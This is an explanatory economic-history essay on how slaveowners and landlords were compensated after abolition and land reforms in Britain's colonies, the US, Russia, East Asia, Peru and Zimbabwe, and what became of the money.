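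Parliament first fixed the total. Commissioners then divided it among the colonies according to the number of enslaved people in each and their average market value, so owners received more per enslaved person where plantations were more productive. The table shows the four colonies where owners received stock.

| Colony | Enslaved people | Compensation | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | 82,807 | £1,734,353 | £21 |
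| Mauritius | 68,613 | £2,112,631 | £31 |
| Cape | 38,427 | £1,247,401 | £32 |
| Virgin Islands | 5,192 | £72,940 | £14 |

The commissioners put the average value of an enslaved person at about £47 in Barbados and £70 in Mauritius. Owners in both colonies received about 44% of the assessed value. If owners everywhere received the same share, the commissioners valued all the people in the scheme at about £45 million.

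Compensation paid at 44% of a slave's assessed value replaced little of the owner's old income. An owner who received £44 for a person valued at £100, and kept the money in 3.5% stock, earned £1.54 a year. France also compensated slaveowners when it abolished slavery in 1848. A year later Louison Picard, a former slaveowner in Senegal, complained that no annuity she could buy with the money would come close to what her slaves' labour had earned her. But most British planters still had their land, and for several years they also had the same workers.

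*The 2nd largest bailout in British history and its economic effects*, an article on the fund manager's blog Bond Vigilantes, puts the number of slaveowners at 46,000, which makes the average payment about £435. Most received much less. Of the awards in stock, about half were for under £100 and nearly 90% for under £500. The largest was £14,466, for 474 enslaved people on Charles Millien's plantation in Mauritius.

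### Nothing for the enslaved

Formal emancipation began in August 1834, but most freed people had to keep working for their former owners without wages. This system was meant to last up to six years but ended in 1838.

Suppose officials valued an enslaved man at £100, and his labour earned his owner £10 a year after the cost of keeping him. The government paid the owner £44. If the man did as much work as before during the four years of apprenticeship, the owner earned another £40, for a total of £84. By one estimate, apprentices' unpaid labour covered between 20% and 50% of the cost of emancipation.

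Some of the apprentices were small children. Magistrates at the Cape apprenticed about 1,464 children who were under six or born after December 1834, compared with fewer than ten in plantation colonies such as Barbados or British Guiana. These figures come from a 2026 study by the historian Swartz, described in Fourie's survey of recent research, *The New Economics of Cape Slavery*. Swartz attributes the difference to the attitudes of individual magistrates.

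The Abolition Act described the money as compensation to those "entitled to the Services of the Slaves" for losing those services. By that reasoning the enslaved had a much stronger claim, since they had provided the services all their lives without wages, yet Parliament gave them neither money nor land. The usual defence of paying the owners is that no abolition bill could have passed otherwise. That may be true, given how many votes the West India Interest had in Parliament, but it does not explain why Parliament didn't compensate the freed people too. In the 1840s many former slaves in Cape Town were living in alleys and cellars near the harbour, where property was cheapest.

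The debt lasted until 2015, when the government redeemed the bond that had absorbed it. Sir Hilary Beckles, who chairs the Caribbean Community's reparations commission, objects that British taxpayers of Caribbean descent helped to repay it, as Fowler reports in *Britain's Slave Owner Compensation Loan, reparations and tax havenry*. Nobody knows how much they repaid because, according to Full Fact, lenders could take their money back at various points before 1927, and the Treasury has no record of how many did.

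### Owners, lenders and agents

Many of the owners lived in Britain. In *The Price of Emancipation*, Draper uses the commissioners' records as a complete census of slaveowners and finds many absentees among the British elite, some of them rentiers and others merchants. University College London's Legacies of British Slavery database builds on the same records, listing the recipients and tracing what they did later.

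History News Network's *Middle-class Londoners who bought into slavery* says that many ordinary Londoners had invested in slavery as they might in any other industry, but the people it names were prominent, including a member of Parliament, a lord mayor of London and the poet Elizabeth Barrett Browning.

*Legacies of slave ownership in Gloucestershire*, by Scott, Richardson and Walmsley, uses the database to identify about 400 recipients in the county. Their awards varied widely. George Wilson Bridges, a clergyman, received £87 for three domestic slaves, while Grantley Berkeley received £14,545 for two plantations in British Guiana. Berkeley, who entered Parliament in 1832, was a member when it voted the money. Scott and colleagues estimate that about half of the £20 million stayed in Britain.

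Much of the money also went to lenders. Planters had borrowed heavily against their estates and the people they enslaved, and a mortgage holder could file a counterclaim for the compensation. Suppose a Barbados planter owned 100 people, whom the commissioners valued at £4,700, and owed £3,000 on a mortgage. His compensation came to about £2,100. If the lender claimed all of it, the planter received no cash and still owed £900. The payment left him better off by reducing his debt, but it gave him no new capital to invest. The lender recovered 70% of a loan that might otherwise have gone bad.

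Some lenders had already become owners because planters failed to repay them. Reid, Irving & Co., a London merchant house, received £17,894 for the 1,229 people it owned on six plantations in the Virgin Islands, almost a quarter of the colony's enslaved population.

Owners who lived overseas faced a further cost, because the government paid all compensation in London and most of them used an agent. Agents at the Cape advertised a commission of 2.5%, while one London house that handled Mauritian claims usually charged 7%. Other agents bought claims for less than their face value, in cash or in goods. Many small owners therefore received less than their official awards, though Fourie notes that researchers still don't know how large the discounts were at the Cape.

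The agency business was very concentrated. Anson and Bennett (2022), in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43*, used the Bank of England's ledgers to study 13,500 payments of government stock worth £3.4 million, and found that ten accounts collected £2.2 million of it. Fourie cites Kate Ekama's 2026 study of an account book from Thomson, Watson & Co., a Cape Town merchant house that handled 830 claims worth about £110,000, nearly a tenth of the colony's compensation. The firm mainly bought claims rather than collecting them for a fee.

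### What recipients did with the money

Anson and Bennett find that recipients of slave compensation and their agents sold their government stock quickly and held almost none of it by 1844. What the compensation was worth later therefore depended on what the owners bought with it or which debts they paid off. Some Irish landlords, by contrast, lived on government stock for decades.

About £1.5 million, or 7.5% of the total compensation, went into banks. Graham (*Wages of sin*, 2018) argues that these banks helped the plantation system survive. In 1836 about 200 Jamaican planters used half of their £450,000 in compensation to help found the Bank of Jamaica. Within three years it had issued nearly £300,000 of banknotes, which planters used to pay wages. Without cash and credit, Graham argues, planters would have had to offer their workers better terms or go out of business.

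The Eastern Province Bank at Grahamstown, in the Cape, raised £26,000 from compensation money and provided £170,000 in short-term loans. According to Graham, the loans helped British settlers take land from the Africans who lived on it and use them as cheap labour to produce wool.

Graham gives good evidence of how planters paid their workers after emancipation, but less evidence of how rich the planters remained, because a plantation could stay in business while its owner went bankrupt and a creditor took over.

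In Britain, recipients invested in railways, merchant banks and country houses. Samuel Baker, a Gloucester merchant, had two claims in Jamaica worth nearly £8,000, one of which he shared with his business partner. He bought a country house, Lypiatt Park, in 1838, invested heavily in local railways and left £30,000 when he died in 1862. If he had invested £8,000 at 5% in 1836 and reinvested the interest, it would have grown to about £28,000 by then, nearly as much as he left. But he might equally have spent the compensation on the house and made the £30,000 in trade.

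Henry Sealy, who owned plantations in Barbados, received about £400 in compensation and put £2,500 into a railway. At least £2,100 of his investment must have come from elsewhere.

The database records that a person received compensation and later bought railway shares, but it can't show whether he would have bought them anyway. To measure the effect of the payment, researchers need to compare slaveowners who received different amounts for reasons unrelated to their wealth or ability.

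### Unequal payments at the Cape

The Cape comes close to providing this. Appraisers there valued each enslaved person individually, taking account of age, sex, skill and recent auction prices. But the commissioners ignored these valuations when they paid the owners. They divided the colony's £1.25 million among broad classes based on sex and occupation, and paid the same amount for each enslaved person in a class.

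In a hypothetical case, two farmers each own one enslaved man in the same class, for which the compensation formula pays £50 per person. An appraiser values the first farmer's man, who is more skilled, at £150 and the second's at £90, so the first farmer recovers 33% of the appraised value and the second recovers 56%. Neither can negotiate, so the difference in their losses comes from the formula.

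In *When Cape slavery ended*, Ekama, Fourie and colleagues transcribed 37,411 of the valuations and matched them to the compensation claims. They argue that the uneven payments affected who had capital after emancipation.

The shortfalls seem to have hurt farming. *Raising capital to raise crops* (Martins, 2020) follows farms in the Stellenbosch district over more than forty years. Martins argues that output fell after emancipation because farmers lost capital as well as labour, the cause historians usually give, since slaves had been an investment that supported production. For example, Cape farmers had used slaves as security for loans, so a farmer who received a third of a man's value could borrow much less than before.

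*Legacies of loss* (Martins, Cilliers and Fourie, 2023) finds that owners who lost more slave wealth died slightly younger. The effect was mostly limited to older owners, who had less time to recover. The paper finds no effect on children who survived infancy. An earlier draft had reported shorter lives for the sons too, and some later work still cites that draft.

Lifespan is a crude measure of a family's wealth, since a son could live to 70 and still be much poorer than his father. But if underpayment had ruined many families, we would expect some trace of it in their children's health.

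Recent research has also cast doubt on two popular claims about the compensation. Fourie and Links (2026), as summarised by Fourie, matched the Dutch-speaking farmers who left the colony in the Great Trek of the 1830s to the 1825 census and found that they had owned fewer slaves than those who stayed. This weakens some historians' argument that low payments drove the farmers to leave. Most of the colony's trade boom of 1836–41, which other historians credited to compensation money, came from a tax loophole that let merchants re-export foreign coffee through the Cape at a low tariff.

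### American slaveowners who received nothing

Every slaveowner at the Cape received some compensation. Among Southern slaveowners in the United States, only those in Washington, D.C., received any, under an 1862 law. The rest lost their slaves without payment, although enslaved people had made up about half of all wealth in the South.

Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, used the census to follow white Southern families across three generations. In 1860 the census recorded each household's wealth and, on a separate list, the people it enslaved. The researchers found the same household heads in the 1870 census, then traced their sons to 1900 and their grandsons to 1940.

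They compared men who were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. A man with ten slaves and a small farm might have had the same fortune as a neighbour with one slave and a large farm, but emancipation cost the man with ten slaves far more. If his sons later did worse than his neighbour's sons, the lost slave wealth was probably the reason.

Figures in the appendix by Ager and colleagues imply that the average wealth of slaveholders in their sample fell by 74% between 1860 and 1870. Personal property, which included slaves, fell by 88% and real estate by 53%. Britain paid its slaveowners 44% of the value of their slaves. If the government had paid slaveholders in the sample the same share of their lost personal property, it would have nearly doubled the wealth the average slaveholder had left.

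The table compares owners of several enslaved people with equally wealthy owners of one. I converted the units so that each figure is the percentage difference between the two groups, and changed nothing else.

| People owned in 1860 | Fathers' wealth, 1870 | Sons' estimated wealth, 1900 | Grandsons' estimated income, 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | −8% | +1% | +2% |
| 4–5 | −19% | 0% | +2% |
| 6–8 | −21% | −2% | +2% |
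| 9–17 | −33% | −7% | +3% |

The largest slaveholders lost 50% to 70% more than equally wealthy families, Leah Boustan says in a 2021 interview for the American Economic Association, *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War*. In 1900, only the sons of men with 9 to 17 slaves were clearly still behind, and their gap was about a fifth of their fathers'. The other differences among sons and grandsons could easily be due to chance.

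The sons' recovery may be less complete than it looks, because the census stopped recording wealth after 1870. The researchers estimated each son's wealth from the typical 1870 wealth of men with his occupation in his county or state. A farmer with 1,000 acres therefore counts as no richer than a farmer with 50 acres in the same county. The same method detected the fathers' losses in 1870, which gives it some support. But the evidence that the sons regained their families' place in the local economy is stronger than the evidence that they regained the money.

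Also, the sons had caught up only with other white Southerners. In their 2019 working paper, Ager and colleagues compare wealthy Southerners with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. By 1870 the richest likely slaveholders had about 73% less wealth than those Northerners. Roughly a quarter of the Southern fathers' losses persisted among their sons in 1900, and a tenth among their grandsons in 1940. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to the South's weaker economy, since families with few or no slaves also fell behind the North.

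### How the American families recovered

Ager and colleagues think social connections are the most likely explanation. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry the daughters of other slaveholders, often from families that had lost less. A father-in-law with some money left was valuable because emancipation had wrecked the credit system. In a sample of more than 8,000 prewar mortgages from three Southern states, those secured by slaves raised 63% of the capital.

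Family connections also helped sons move into new kinds of work. Edward Copelan, whose Georgia plantation family had lost its slaves and much of its wealth, took a job as a clerk and became a successful merchant. In North Carolina, more than 60% of the owners of the new textile mills came from prominent planter or farming families.

This evidence is only suggestive, because rich families tend to marry each other whether or not it helps them recover from a loss. The researchers did find reasons to doubt some other explanations. Slaveholders' sons also recovered in towns, where the comparison families included merchants and manufacturers who presumably had just as much business sense. They recovered in counties that grew little cotton too, where experience of running a plantation was less useful.

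Land is another possible reason. Congress considered breaking up the estates of former rebels, but the idea had failed by 1866 and most landowners kept their property. Real estate made up 71% of the average slaveholder's remaining wealth in 1870.

In a 2019 summary of their work, Ager and colleagues try to test what would have happened if the planters had also lost their land. They look at a coastal strip that the Union army confiscated and areas that General Sherman's troops devastated. Wealthy families there lost up to 40% more than similar families in neighbouring counties, but their sons still caught up. But the confiscation was temporary, and Sherman's troops burned barns and crops without taking anyone's title to the land. The test shows that families could recover from the destruction of their farms, but not that they could have recovered from losing them permanently.

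Planters also regained political power. Southern states passed vagrancy laws, which punished Black people without a job, and anti-enticement laws, which barred employers from offering better terms to another employer's workers. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups terrorised Black workers. Freed people still moved in search of better contracts, and planters had to offer them more than they had received under slavery.

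These laws can't explain why slaveholders' sons caught up with their equally wealthy neighbours, because the neighbours benefited from them too, but they may help explain why neither group fell further. The same is true of land, which the neighbours' families owned even more of.

### What difference did payment make?

In the United States, a slaveowning family could recover its local standing within two generations without compensation. So if descendants of British slaveowners or of samurai were among the elite a century later, compensation may not be the reason. Many of them had land, education and well-placed relatives, as the American families did.

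Despite this comparison, the British payment did protect owners and their lenders. An owner who received 44% of his slaves' value and four years of free labour avoided most of the losses that the American fathers suffered in the 1860s. American lenders lost money too. In one Louisiana parish, according to a historian whom Ager and colleagues cite, people who had bought slaves on credit before the war no longer had to pay for them. In Britain, a lender in the same position could claim the buyer's compensation.

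The payment may have mattered most to the freed people, who received none of it. If Graham is right, compensation gave Jamaican planters the cash to pay wages and keep their plantations running much as before. American planters had little cash after the war. They failed to keep freed people working in gangs and had to divide their estates among tenants, many of whom gave a share of the crop as rent. In the five main cotton states, the share of farmland in units of 500 acres or more fell from a third in 1860 to 11% in 1870. Historians disagree about how much sharecroppers gained, but one quoted by Ager and colleagues calls the end of gang labour "a major concession to the freedmen."

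The war, the collapse of Southern banks and the freed people's brief period of political power also weakened the planters, so a lack of compensation was at most one cause. Washington, D.C., might offer a cleaner test. Its slaveowners received compensation in 1862, while those in neighbouring Maryland lost their slaves two years later and received nothing. Researchers could follow both groups through the same censuses to see whether the payment made any difference to their children.

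## What happened to landlords whom land reforms paid in bonds?

Landlords who were paid in bonds often lost most of the money, more through inflation than through default. Japan's bonds lost more than 90% of their purchasing power in about four years. Taiwan's bonds, which the government repaid in crops, kept their purchasing power, but the price paid for the land was low. Peru's bonds became almost worthless, and their owners have been in dispute with the state for decades. Zimbabwe issued its first bonds to white farmers in 2025, 25 years after it began seizing their farms.

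### Russia's redemption certificates

When Alexander II freed Russia's serfs in 1861, the nobles who owned them officially received payment only for the land that the peasants now had to buy, not for the peasants themselves. The price was 16⅔ times the obrok, the yearly dues that peasants paid in place of labour, because that sum would yield the same income at 6% interest. The state advanced the noble up to four fifths of the price, mostly in interest-bearing certificates, and the peasants repaid the state over 49 years. They owed the rest directly to the noble, but he lost it if he forced them to buy.

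For dues of 1,000 roubles a year, the price was 16,667 roubles, of which the state paid 13,333. At 5% interest, that sum earned 667 roubles a year, or 67% of the old dues. A noble who also collected the remaining fifth of the price and invested it at 5% would have kept 83%.

The nobles had helped draft these terms. History Today's *The Emancipation of the Russian Serfs, 1861* says that the compensation was far above the land's market value and that landowners chose which land to give up and kept the best. A widely used Russian estimate from 1906 puts the total price at 867 million roubles, against 648 million at the market prices of 1863–72. Most of the excess was in the north, where the soil was poor and peasants earned much of the money for their dues from crafts and wages. Because the price was based on those dues, it paid nobles for the serfs' earning power as well as the land.

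Many nobles received little of the money because they had mortgaged their estates and serfs to state banks. Каленюк's *Крестьянская Реформа В России 1861 Г*, a study of the reform's finances, finds that the redemption operation let the state recover these debts. Thomas's *Serfdom In Russia*, an old American handbook, puts the cancelled mortgages at $152 million, or 47% of a total cost of about $325 million. The handbook is a weak source for exact sums, but nobody doubts that the deductions were large.

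Suppose the noble with dues of 1,000 roubles owed 6,000 to a state bank. He received 7,333 roubles in certificates, which paid 367 a year. His old net income was 700 roubles a year, after perhaps 300 in interest on the debt, so the certificates replaced 52% of it.

He might also have had to sell his certificates. His serfs had worked his fields with their own horses and ploughs, so he now needed cash to buy animals and hire labour. In the 1860s the certificates traded well below face value. At 75 roubles per 100, his 7,333 roubles of certificates would have fetched 5,500.

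At first the law didn't require nobles to sell, and the peasants went on paying dues, so nobles who disliked the terms could wait. Landowners and peasants had completed only 7.4% of the expected agreements by the end of 1862 and 18% by the end of 1865. A law of 1881 made the exchange compulsory, as Japan had done with its initially voluntary offer to the samurai.

By 1905 the nobles owned about two fifths less land than they had kept after emancipation. Land prices were rising steeply and many nobles were moving into government service and the professions, so some probably sold because the price was good, though historians used to treat the decline as proof of ruin. The Bolsheviks later took the remaining estates and in February 1918 repudiated the state's debts. A family that had put its redemption money back into Russian government bonds lost the principal, after collecting interest for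 up to half a century.

### Three reforms in East Asia

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan broke up their landlords' holdings within about seven years of each other, with American encouragement and communist land reforms nearby. All three governments bought the land at prices they set and resold it to the tenants. They differed in how they protected the landlords' compensation from inflation.

| | Japan, 1946–50 | South Korea, from 1950 | Taiwan, 1953 |
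|---|---|---|---|
| Price of rice land | 40 times an official rental value | 1.5 years' harvest | 2.5 years' harvest |
| Tenanted land a resident landlord could keep | About 1 hectare in most of the country | None | 3 hectares of medium-grade paddy |
| Payment | Bonds for a fixed sum in yen | Bonds stated in grain but paid in cash over 5 years | 70% in bonds repaid in crops over 10 years, 30% in company shares |

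### Japan's fixed price

Japan's *Law concerning the Special Measure for the Establishment of Owner Farmer* (1946) aimed to give cultivators "the fruits of their labour fairly" and to make the countryside more democratic. The government bought all the tenanted land of absentee owners, resident landlords' tenanted land above one chō (just under a hectare), and owner-farmed land above three chō, according to the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries of Japan's *Japan's post-war agrucultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*. Elected commissions ran the programme in each town and village. *Land Reform in Japan* (Williamson, 1951) counts 11,392 of them, each originally with five seats for tenants, three for owners and two for owner-cultivators.

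The average price of paddy land was about 760 yen per tan (a tenth of a chō), and landlords received a subsidy of about 220 yen per tan on top. They therefore received about 9,800 yen per chō, mostly in bonds that paid less than 4% interest. The government did not change the price for the rest of the programme.

The Bank of Japan's wholesale price index rose about fifteenfold between 1946 and 1950. By then 9,800 yen bought what 650 yen had bought in 1946, so the landlord had lost 93% of the payment's real value. Landlords who sold later in the programme received the same number of yen, although prices had already risen nearly eightfold by 1948. Their losses went to the former tenants, who also owed a fixed sum in yen, and many of whom paid it off within a year or two.

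Taiwan Review, a magazine published by Taiwan's government, wrote that the Japanese arrangement "looked almost like confiscation". The magazine had a reason to make Taiwan's own reform look good, but the price figures support this description.

The landlords were not destitute, however. A resident landlord could keep the fields he worked himself and up to a hectare that he rented out, and the reform exempted forests. Many landlords became bitter when former tenants sold their old fields for housing and factories in the 1950s, at prices far above what the government had paid.

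Japan's landlords first went to court, but in December 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that the official price was "just compensation" under the new constitution. It said that just compensation did not always require the full market price. The landlords then turned to politicians, who needed rural votes, and in 1965 parliament granted a further payment, in interest-free bonds, to people whose land the state had bought. The government called this a benefit rather than compensation, because the court had already ruled that the state owed them nothing more.

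The 1965 law shows that a legal settlement doesn't end a claim if the people who lost can still vote. But the law came nearly twenty years after the reform, and many of the original owners had died by then.

### South Korea's bonds in wartime

South Korea passed its land reform law in June 1949 and amended it the following March, three months before the war with the North began. Landlords' compensation was set at one and a half times the land's yearly harvest. American occupation authorities had capped rents at a third of the harvest in 1945, so this price equaled 4.5 years of the legal rent, or three years of the traditional rent of half the crop. SaKong and Koh (2010), in *The Korean Economy*, describe the forced prices as well below the market.

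Many landlords saw the reform coming and sold to their tenants privately. Shin finds in *Land Reform in Korea, 1950* that the government distributed 577,000 chungbo (about a hectare each) to more than 1.6 million farmers, only about 70% of what it had planned. That was 19% of the country's farmland. A landlord who sold early probably also got a poor price, but he had cash before the war and could put it into goods or a business.

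The rest received bonds that stated the debt as a quantity of grain, payable in five yearly instalments. By most accounts, the bonds lost much of their value. This happened because the government paid in cash, at an official grain price well below the market price, and the war delayed the payments. Asia Business Daily says a sixteenfold rise in prices during the war made the bonds worthless, but inflation alone could not have done this, because the debt was measured in grain.

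Suppose a landlord gave up land that grew 100 bags of rice a year and had earned him 33 bags a year in legal rent. The government owed him the value of 150 bags, paid in cash at 30 bags a year for five years. If the official price was half the market price, the first instalment bought only 15 bags. If it also arrived a year late and prices had doubled in the meantime, it bought seven or eight.

The government also accepted land bonds at face value as payment for the factories, mines and shops it was selling off, which had belonged to Japanese owners. If bonds with a face value of 100 won sold for 40 in the market, a merchant could buy them from landlords and use them to acquire a factory for 40% of its official price. A landlord could buy a business directly with his own bonds, but few landlords had enough bonds for a whole business and could feed their families in the meantime. The rule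 kept up some demand for the bonds, but people with cash were in the best position to profit from it.

To find out how many landlords became businessmen, researchers would need a list matching bondholders with factory buyers. Economists have done more work on how the reform affected farmers. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, find that farm productivity and school enrolment rose more in places where more farmers had been tenants. That is good evidence that the reform helped rural areas, but it doesn't show what happened to the landlords' children.

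### Taiwan's bonds in rice

Taiwan's government did the most to protect landlords from inflation. It had good reason to, since its leaders had just lost mainland China to the communists after a hyperinflation that ruined people who had saved in paper money.

Taiwan's land reform had three stages, according to a recent study by the economists Kim and Wang. In 1949 the government capped rents at 37.5% of the harvest. In 1951 it sold tenants the public land that had belonged to Japanese colonists, and in 1953 it began to buy out private landlords. In this last stage, Taiwan Today reports, the government transferred 139,240 hectares to 194,823 families.

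Landlords received 70% of the price in bonds, which the government repaid in 20 half-yearly instalments with 4% interest. The bonds were payable in rice for paddy fields and in sweet potatoes, the main crop, for dry land. The government could promise this because tenants also paid their instalments in crops, which it passed on to the bondholders, so a rise in prices cost the treasury nothing.

Taiwan Review reported in the 1950s that Wolf Ladejinsky, the American expert who had advised on the Japanese reform, admired these bonds and regretted that Japan had not issued similar ones.

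The protection was real, but the price it applied to was low. Landlords received two and a half years' harvest, which equalled 6.7 years of rent at the legal cap of 37.5% of the harvest. For example, a hectare that grew five tonnes of rice a year had a legal rent of 1.875 tonnes and a price of 12.5 tonnes, of which 8.75 came in bonds. The first year's interest on those bonds was about 0.35 tonnes, or 19% of the legal rent.

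The landlord also received part of the principal every six months. If all 20 instalments were equal, he collected 1.07 tonnes of rice a year, or 57% of his former rent. The payments stopped after ten years. He could live on them for that decade or save part of each instalment, but he could not replace the rent. If rice became cheaper relative to other goods, his instalments also bought less.

Even so, Taiwanese landlords recovered nearly all the value the government had promised on their bonds, while Japanese landlords recovered perhaps a fifteenth. Inflation affected what landlords received far more than the price formula did.

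Taiwan's landlords may have received better terms partly because they had more influence than most accounts allow. *兼顧地主的土地改革* ("Land reform that takes account of landlords"), a study of how the 1953 law was passed, disputes the usual view that the Nationalists, who had come from the mainland, owed local landlords nothing and could impose what they liked. It describes a conservative party that wanted reform because of its rivalry with the communists but insisted that the reform also respect landlords' interests. The rice bonds and the right to keep three hectares fit that interpretation, though a government afraid of renewed inflation might have chosen the same bonds anyway.

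### Did Taiwan's landlords become industrialists?

Landlords received the remaining 30% of the price in shares of four state companies, which made cement, paper, and various industrial and farm products. According to the popular story, these shares turned rural landlords into the founders of Taiwanese industry.

Some landlords became industrialists. Koo Chen-fu, whose family had been among the largest landowners in Taiwan, helped privatize Taiwan Cement in 1954 and later ran it for decades. But the Koos were already rich and well connected, with interests beyond farming.

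The typical landlord had much less. According to official counts, about 106,000 landlord families had to sell, so each gave up about 1.3 hectares on average. With the yield in the earlier example, the average family's shares were worth roughly five tonnes of rice at the government's valuation, or less than three years' rent on the land it had lost. That was too little to start a factory but enough for a passive stake in a company.

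Most families also had little reason to keep the shares. They had never owned any, Taiwan had no stock exchange until 1962, and the government itself had set the value of the companies. Many landlords are said to have sold early and below face value to brokers and richer investors. If they did, control of the companies passed to a few buyers, and the landlords generally ended up with little cash.

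Descendants of landlords still resent the shares. *1950s Part 5* (2015), a local history blog from Danshui in northern Taiwan, describes them as "worthless stocks of unprofitable nationalized corporations". That is an overstatement, because cement shares in particular became valuable. But a family that sold in 1954 at, say, 40% of face value missed the later rise. For land priced at 100, it would have received shares with a face value of 30 and sold them for 12.

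The most important missing evidence is a count of how many landlords sold their shares, when and for how much, which the companies' share registers for 1953 to 1960 could supply. Until someone traces the names in those registers, the Koos are an example of what a large owner could do, and the arithmetic suggests that nearly all other landlords held too little to do the same. As with the samurai's bank stock, a few great families held enough shares to matter and most recipients did not.

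### Peru's unpaid bonds

General Juan Velasco's military government began to break up Peru's great estates in 1969. It paid for most of the land in bonds with terms of 20 to 30 years and coupons of 4% to 6%. The bonds were for fixed sums in soles and were not indexed to inflation.

Hyperinflation in the late 1980s wiped out nearly all the value of Peru's land reform bonds. In 1985 Peru replaced the sol with the inti, at a thousand to one, and in 1991 it replaced the inti with the new sol, at a million to one. A bond for a million old soles then had a face value of a thousandth of a new sol. The government could have paid the bonds' face value for almost nothing, but by the early 1990s it had stopped paying altogether.

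The claims revived in 2001, when Peru's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the state must pay the bonds at their current value. The government still didn't pay, and in July 2013 the tribunal ordered it to act, giving it six months to issue the rules, two years to recognise the debt and eight years to pay it. Reuters' *Peru court orders government to pay 40-year-old bonds worth billions* (2013) put the expected bill at several billion dollars.

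Between 2006 and 2008 an American investment firm, Gramercy, had bought about 9,600 of the bonds from Peruvian owners for $33.2 million, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Change of trend* (2023). In 2016 the firm brought a claim against Peru under a trade treaty between the two countries.

The dispute was over how to value a debt after hyperinflation. One method multiplies the original sum by the rise in consumer prices. Another converts it into dollars at an old exchange rate and adds interest. When prices have risen a millionfold, a small change in the starting date or the exchange rate can change the result enormously. The table gives the main figures for Gramercy's bonds, with averages per bond.

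| Valuation | Total | Per bond |
|---|---|---|
| Price Gramercy paid the owners, 2006–08 | $33.2 million | $3,500 |
| Payment under Peru's 2014 decrees | $861,000 | $90 |
| Gramercy's claim | $1.8 billion | $188,000 |
| Tribunal's award with costs, 2022 | about $100 million | $10,400 |
| Final settlement | $85 million | $8,900 |

The second and fourth figures come from Gramercy (2022), and the third comes from Hanson (2022), *Gramercy Awarded $100M Of $1.8B Peru Land Bond Claim*. Gramercy claimed about 2,000 times what the government's formula would have paid for the same bonds.

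The tribunal seems to have avoided choosing between them. The Government of Peru's *Peruvian State reduces its debt with Gramercy by US$ 25 million* describes the award as compensation for what Gramercy had invested in the bonds. The amounts are consistent with this, since $33.2 million at the award's rate of 7.22% compound interest grows to about $94 million in fifteen years. The award thus gave Gramercy its money back with interest, but not the value it had claimed for the land debt. Gramercy later settled for $85 million, about 2.6 times its outlay before legal costs, and Peru cancelled the bonds.

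The families who sold to Gramercy received about $3,500 a bond on average, more than thirty years after the reform began. At the government's 2014 rate, they would have received $90. They couldn't have won the award themselves, because the treaty protected American investors. A Peruvian who kept his bonds had to rely on Peru's own courts and ministries. British taxpayers had backed the Irish land stock in a similar way, but the treaty protected the Peruvian bonds only after a foreigner had bought them.

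### Zimbabwe pays for buildings, not land

At independence in 1980, about 4,000 white farmers held nearly half of Zimbabwe's productive farmland, the result of colonial seizures. From 2000, Robert Mugabe's government gave their farms to black Zimbabweans. International IDEA's *Zimbabwe makes first compensation payments for farm seizures* (2025) counts about 4,500 farms taken, many with violence.

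In 2020 the government signed the Global Compensation Deed with the former owners, promising them $3.5 billion for improvements such as buildings, dams and irrigation. Andrew Pascoe, president of the Commercial Farmers' Union, told Daily Maverick (2020) that the constitution does not entitle most white farmers to compensation for the land itself. Black owners who had lost farms, and foreigners protected by investment treaties, could seek compensation for the land or ask for it back.

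Payment was slow. *Zimbabwe starts paying white farmers* (Rukuni, 2021) reported a first transfer of $1 million from a state-linked mining company, while the Zimbabwean government asked for more time to find the rest. In 2023 the government changed its offer to 1% in cash and 99% in Treasury bonds, according to *Zimbabwe's farmers push on as land grab compensation flounders* (Nova News).

The government made the first payments on these terms in March and April 2025. The Zimbabwe Ministry of Finance's *Government of Zimbabwe delivers on commitment* (2025) reports that officials had approved claims for 740 farms and paid $3.1 million in cash for the first 378, out of a total of $311 million. According to Polity's *Zimbabwe issues dollar bonds to pay ex-farmers for land grabs* (2025), the bonds are in US dollars, pay 2% a year and mature after two to ten years.

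The owners in this group therefore received an average of about $8,200 in cash and $815,000 in bonds per farm. The bonds pay about $16,300 a year in interest until they begin to mature. Because they are in dollars, they protect the owners from Zimbabwe's inflation, which has wiped out savings more than once. But if American prices rise by 3% a year, a 2% coupon does not preserve the value of the principal. The coupon is also very low for a government with Zimbabwe's record of default. If buyers wanted a return of 12%, a ten-year bond would sell for about $44 per $100 of face value and a two-year bond for about $83.

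Zimbabwe's government has tried to make the bonds easier to sell. Kadzere, a Zimbabwean business reporter, writes that payments on them are tax-free, that banks can count them as liquid assets, and that the government planned to list them on the Victoria Falls Stock Exchange. Being able to sell the bonds matters because many of the owners are old. One owner, a Mr Baisley, said in The Star's *Zimbabwe still divided over land 25 years after white farmers evicted* (2025) that the deal was reasonably fair. He meant to sell some of his bonds at once to pay medical bills and care for his sick parents, so the market price will matter more to him than the face value.

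Other farmers have refused. Deon Theron, who speaks for some of them, argues that the switch to bonds annulled the 2020 agreement. He points out that the bonds are unsecured and that owners could do little if the government failed to pay. The Observer Zimbabwe's *Former farm owners divided over compensation deal* reports that some critics call the payments merely symbolic, while Pascoe, who leads a group that accepted them, is grateful for progress after years of uncertainty.

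By the autumn of 2026 the government had covered about 15% of the $3.5 billion it promised in 2020. The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026) gives a total of $508 million, including $12.6 million in cash, while EFE's *Zimbabue pagó cerca de 521 millones de dólares a granjeros blancos* (2026) quotes a government spokesman's figure of about $521 million. The two figures agree if the $508 million is bonds alone. The cash is less than 0.4% of the promised sum. Officials count the bonds as payment, but the farmers will only find out what they are worth as they mature over the coming decade.

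Foreign owners with treaty protection have done much better. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026) lists 93 such farms with claims of $130.5 million. Most of their owners are Dutch, Swiss or German. By August 2026 the government had paid $40 million, or 31%, from its yearly budgets. It had set aside another $20 million for 2026 and promised the remaining $70.5 million in 2027 and 2028.

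Zimbabwe has a reason to treat them well. It is trying to settle its foreign debts, and *Zimbabwe's payments to former white farmers reach $508million* (2026) links the compensation to the government's hope of borrowing on international markets again. This also gives the local farmers some security, but only while the government expects to borrow.

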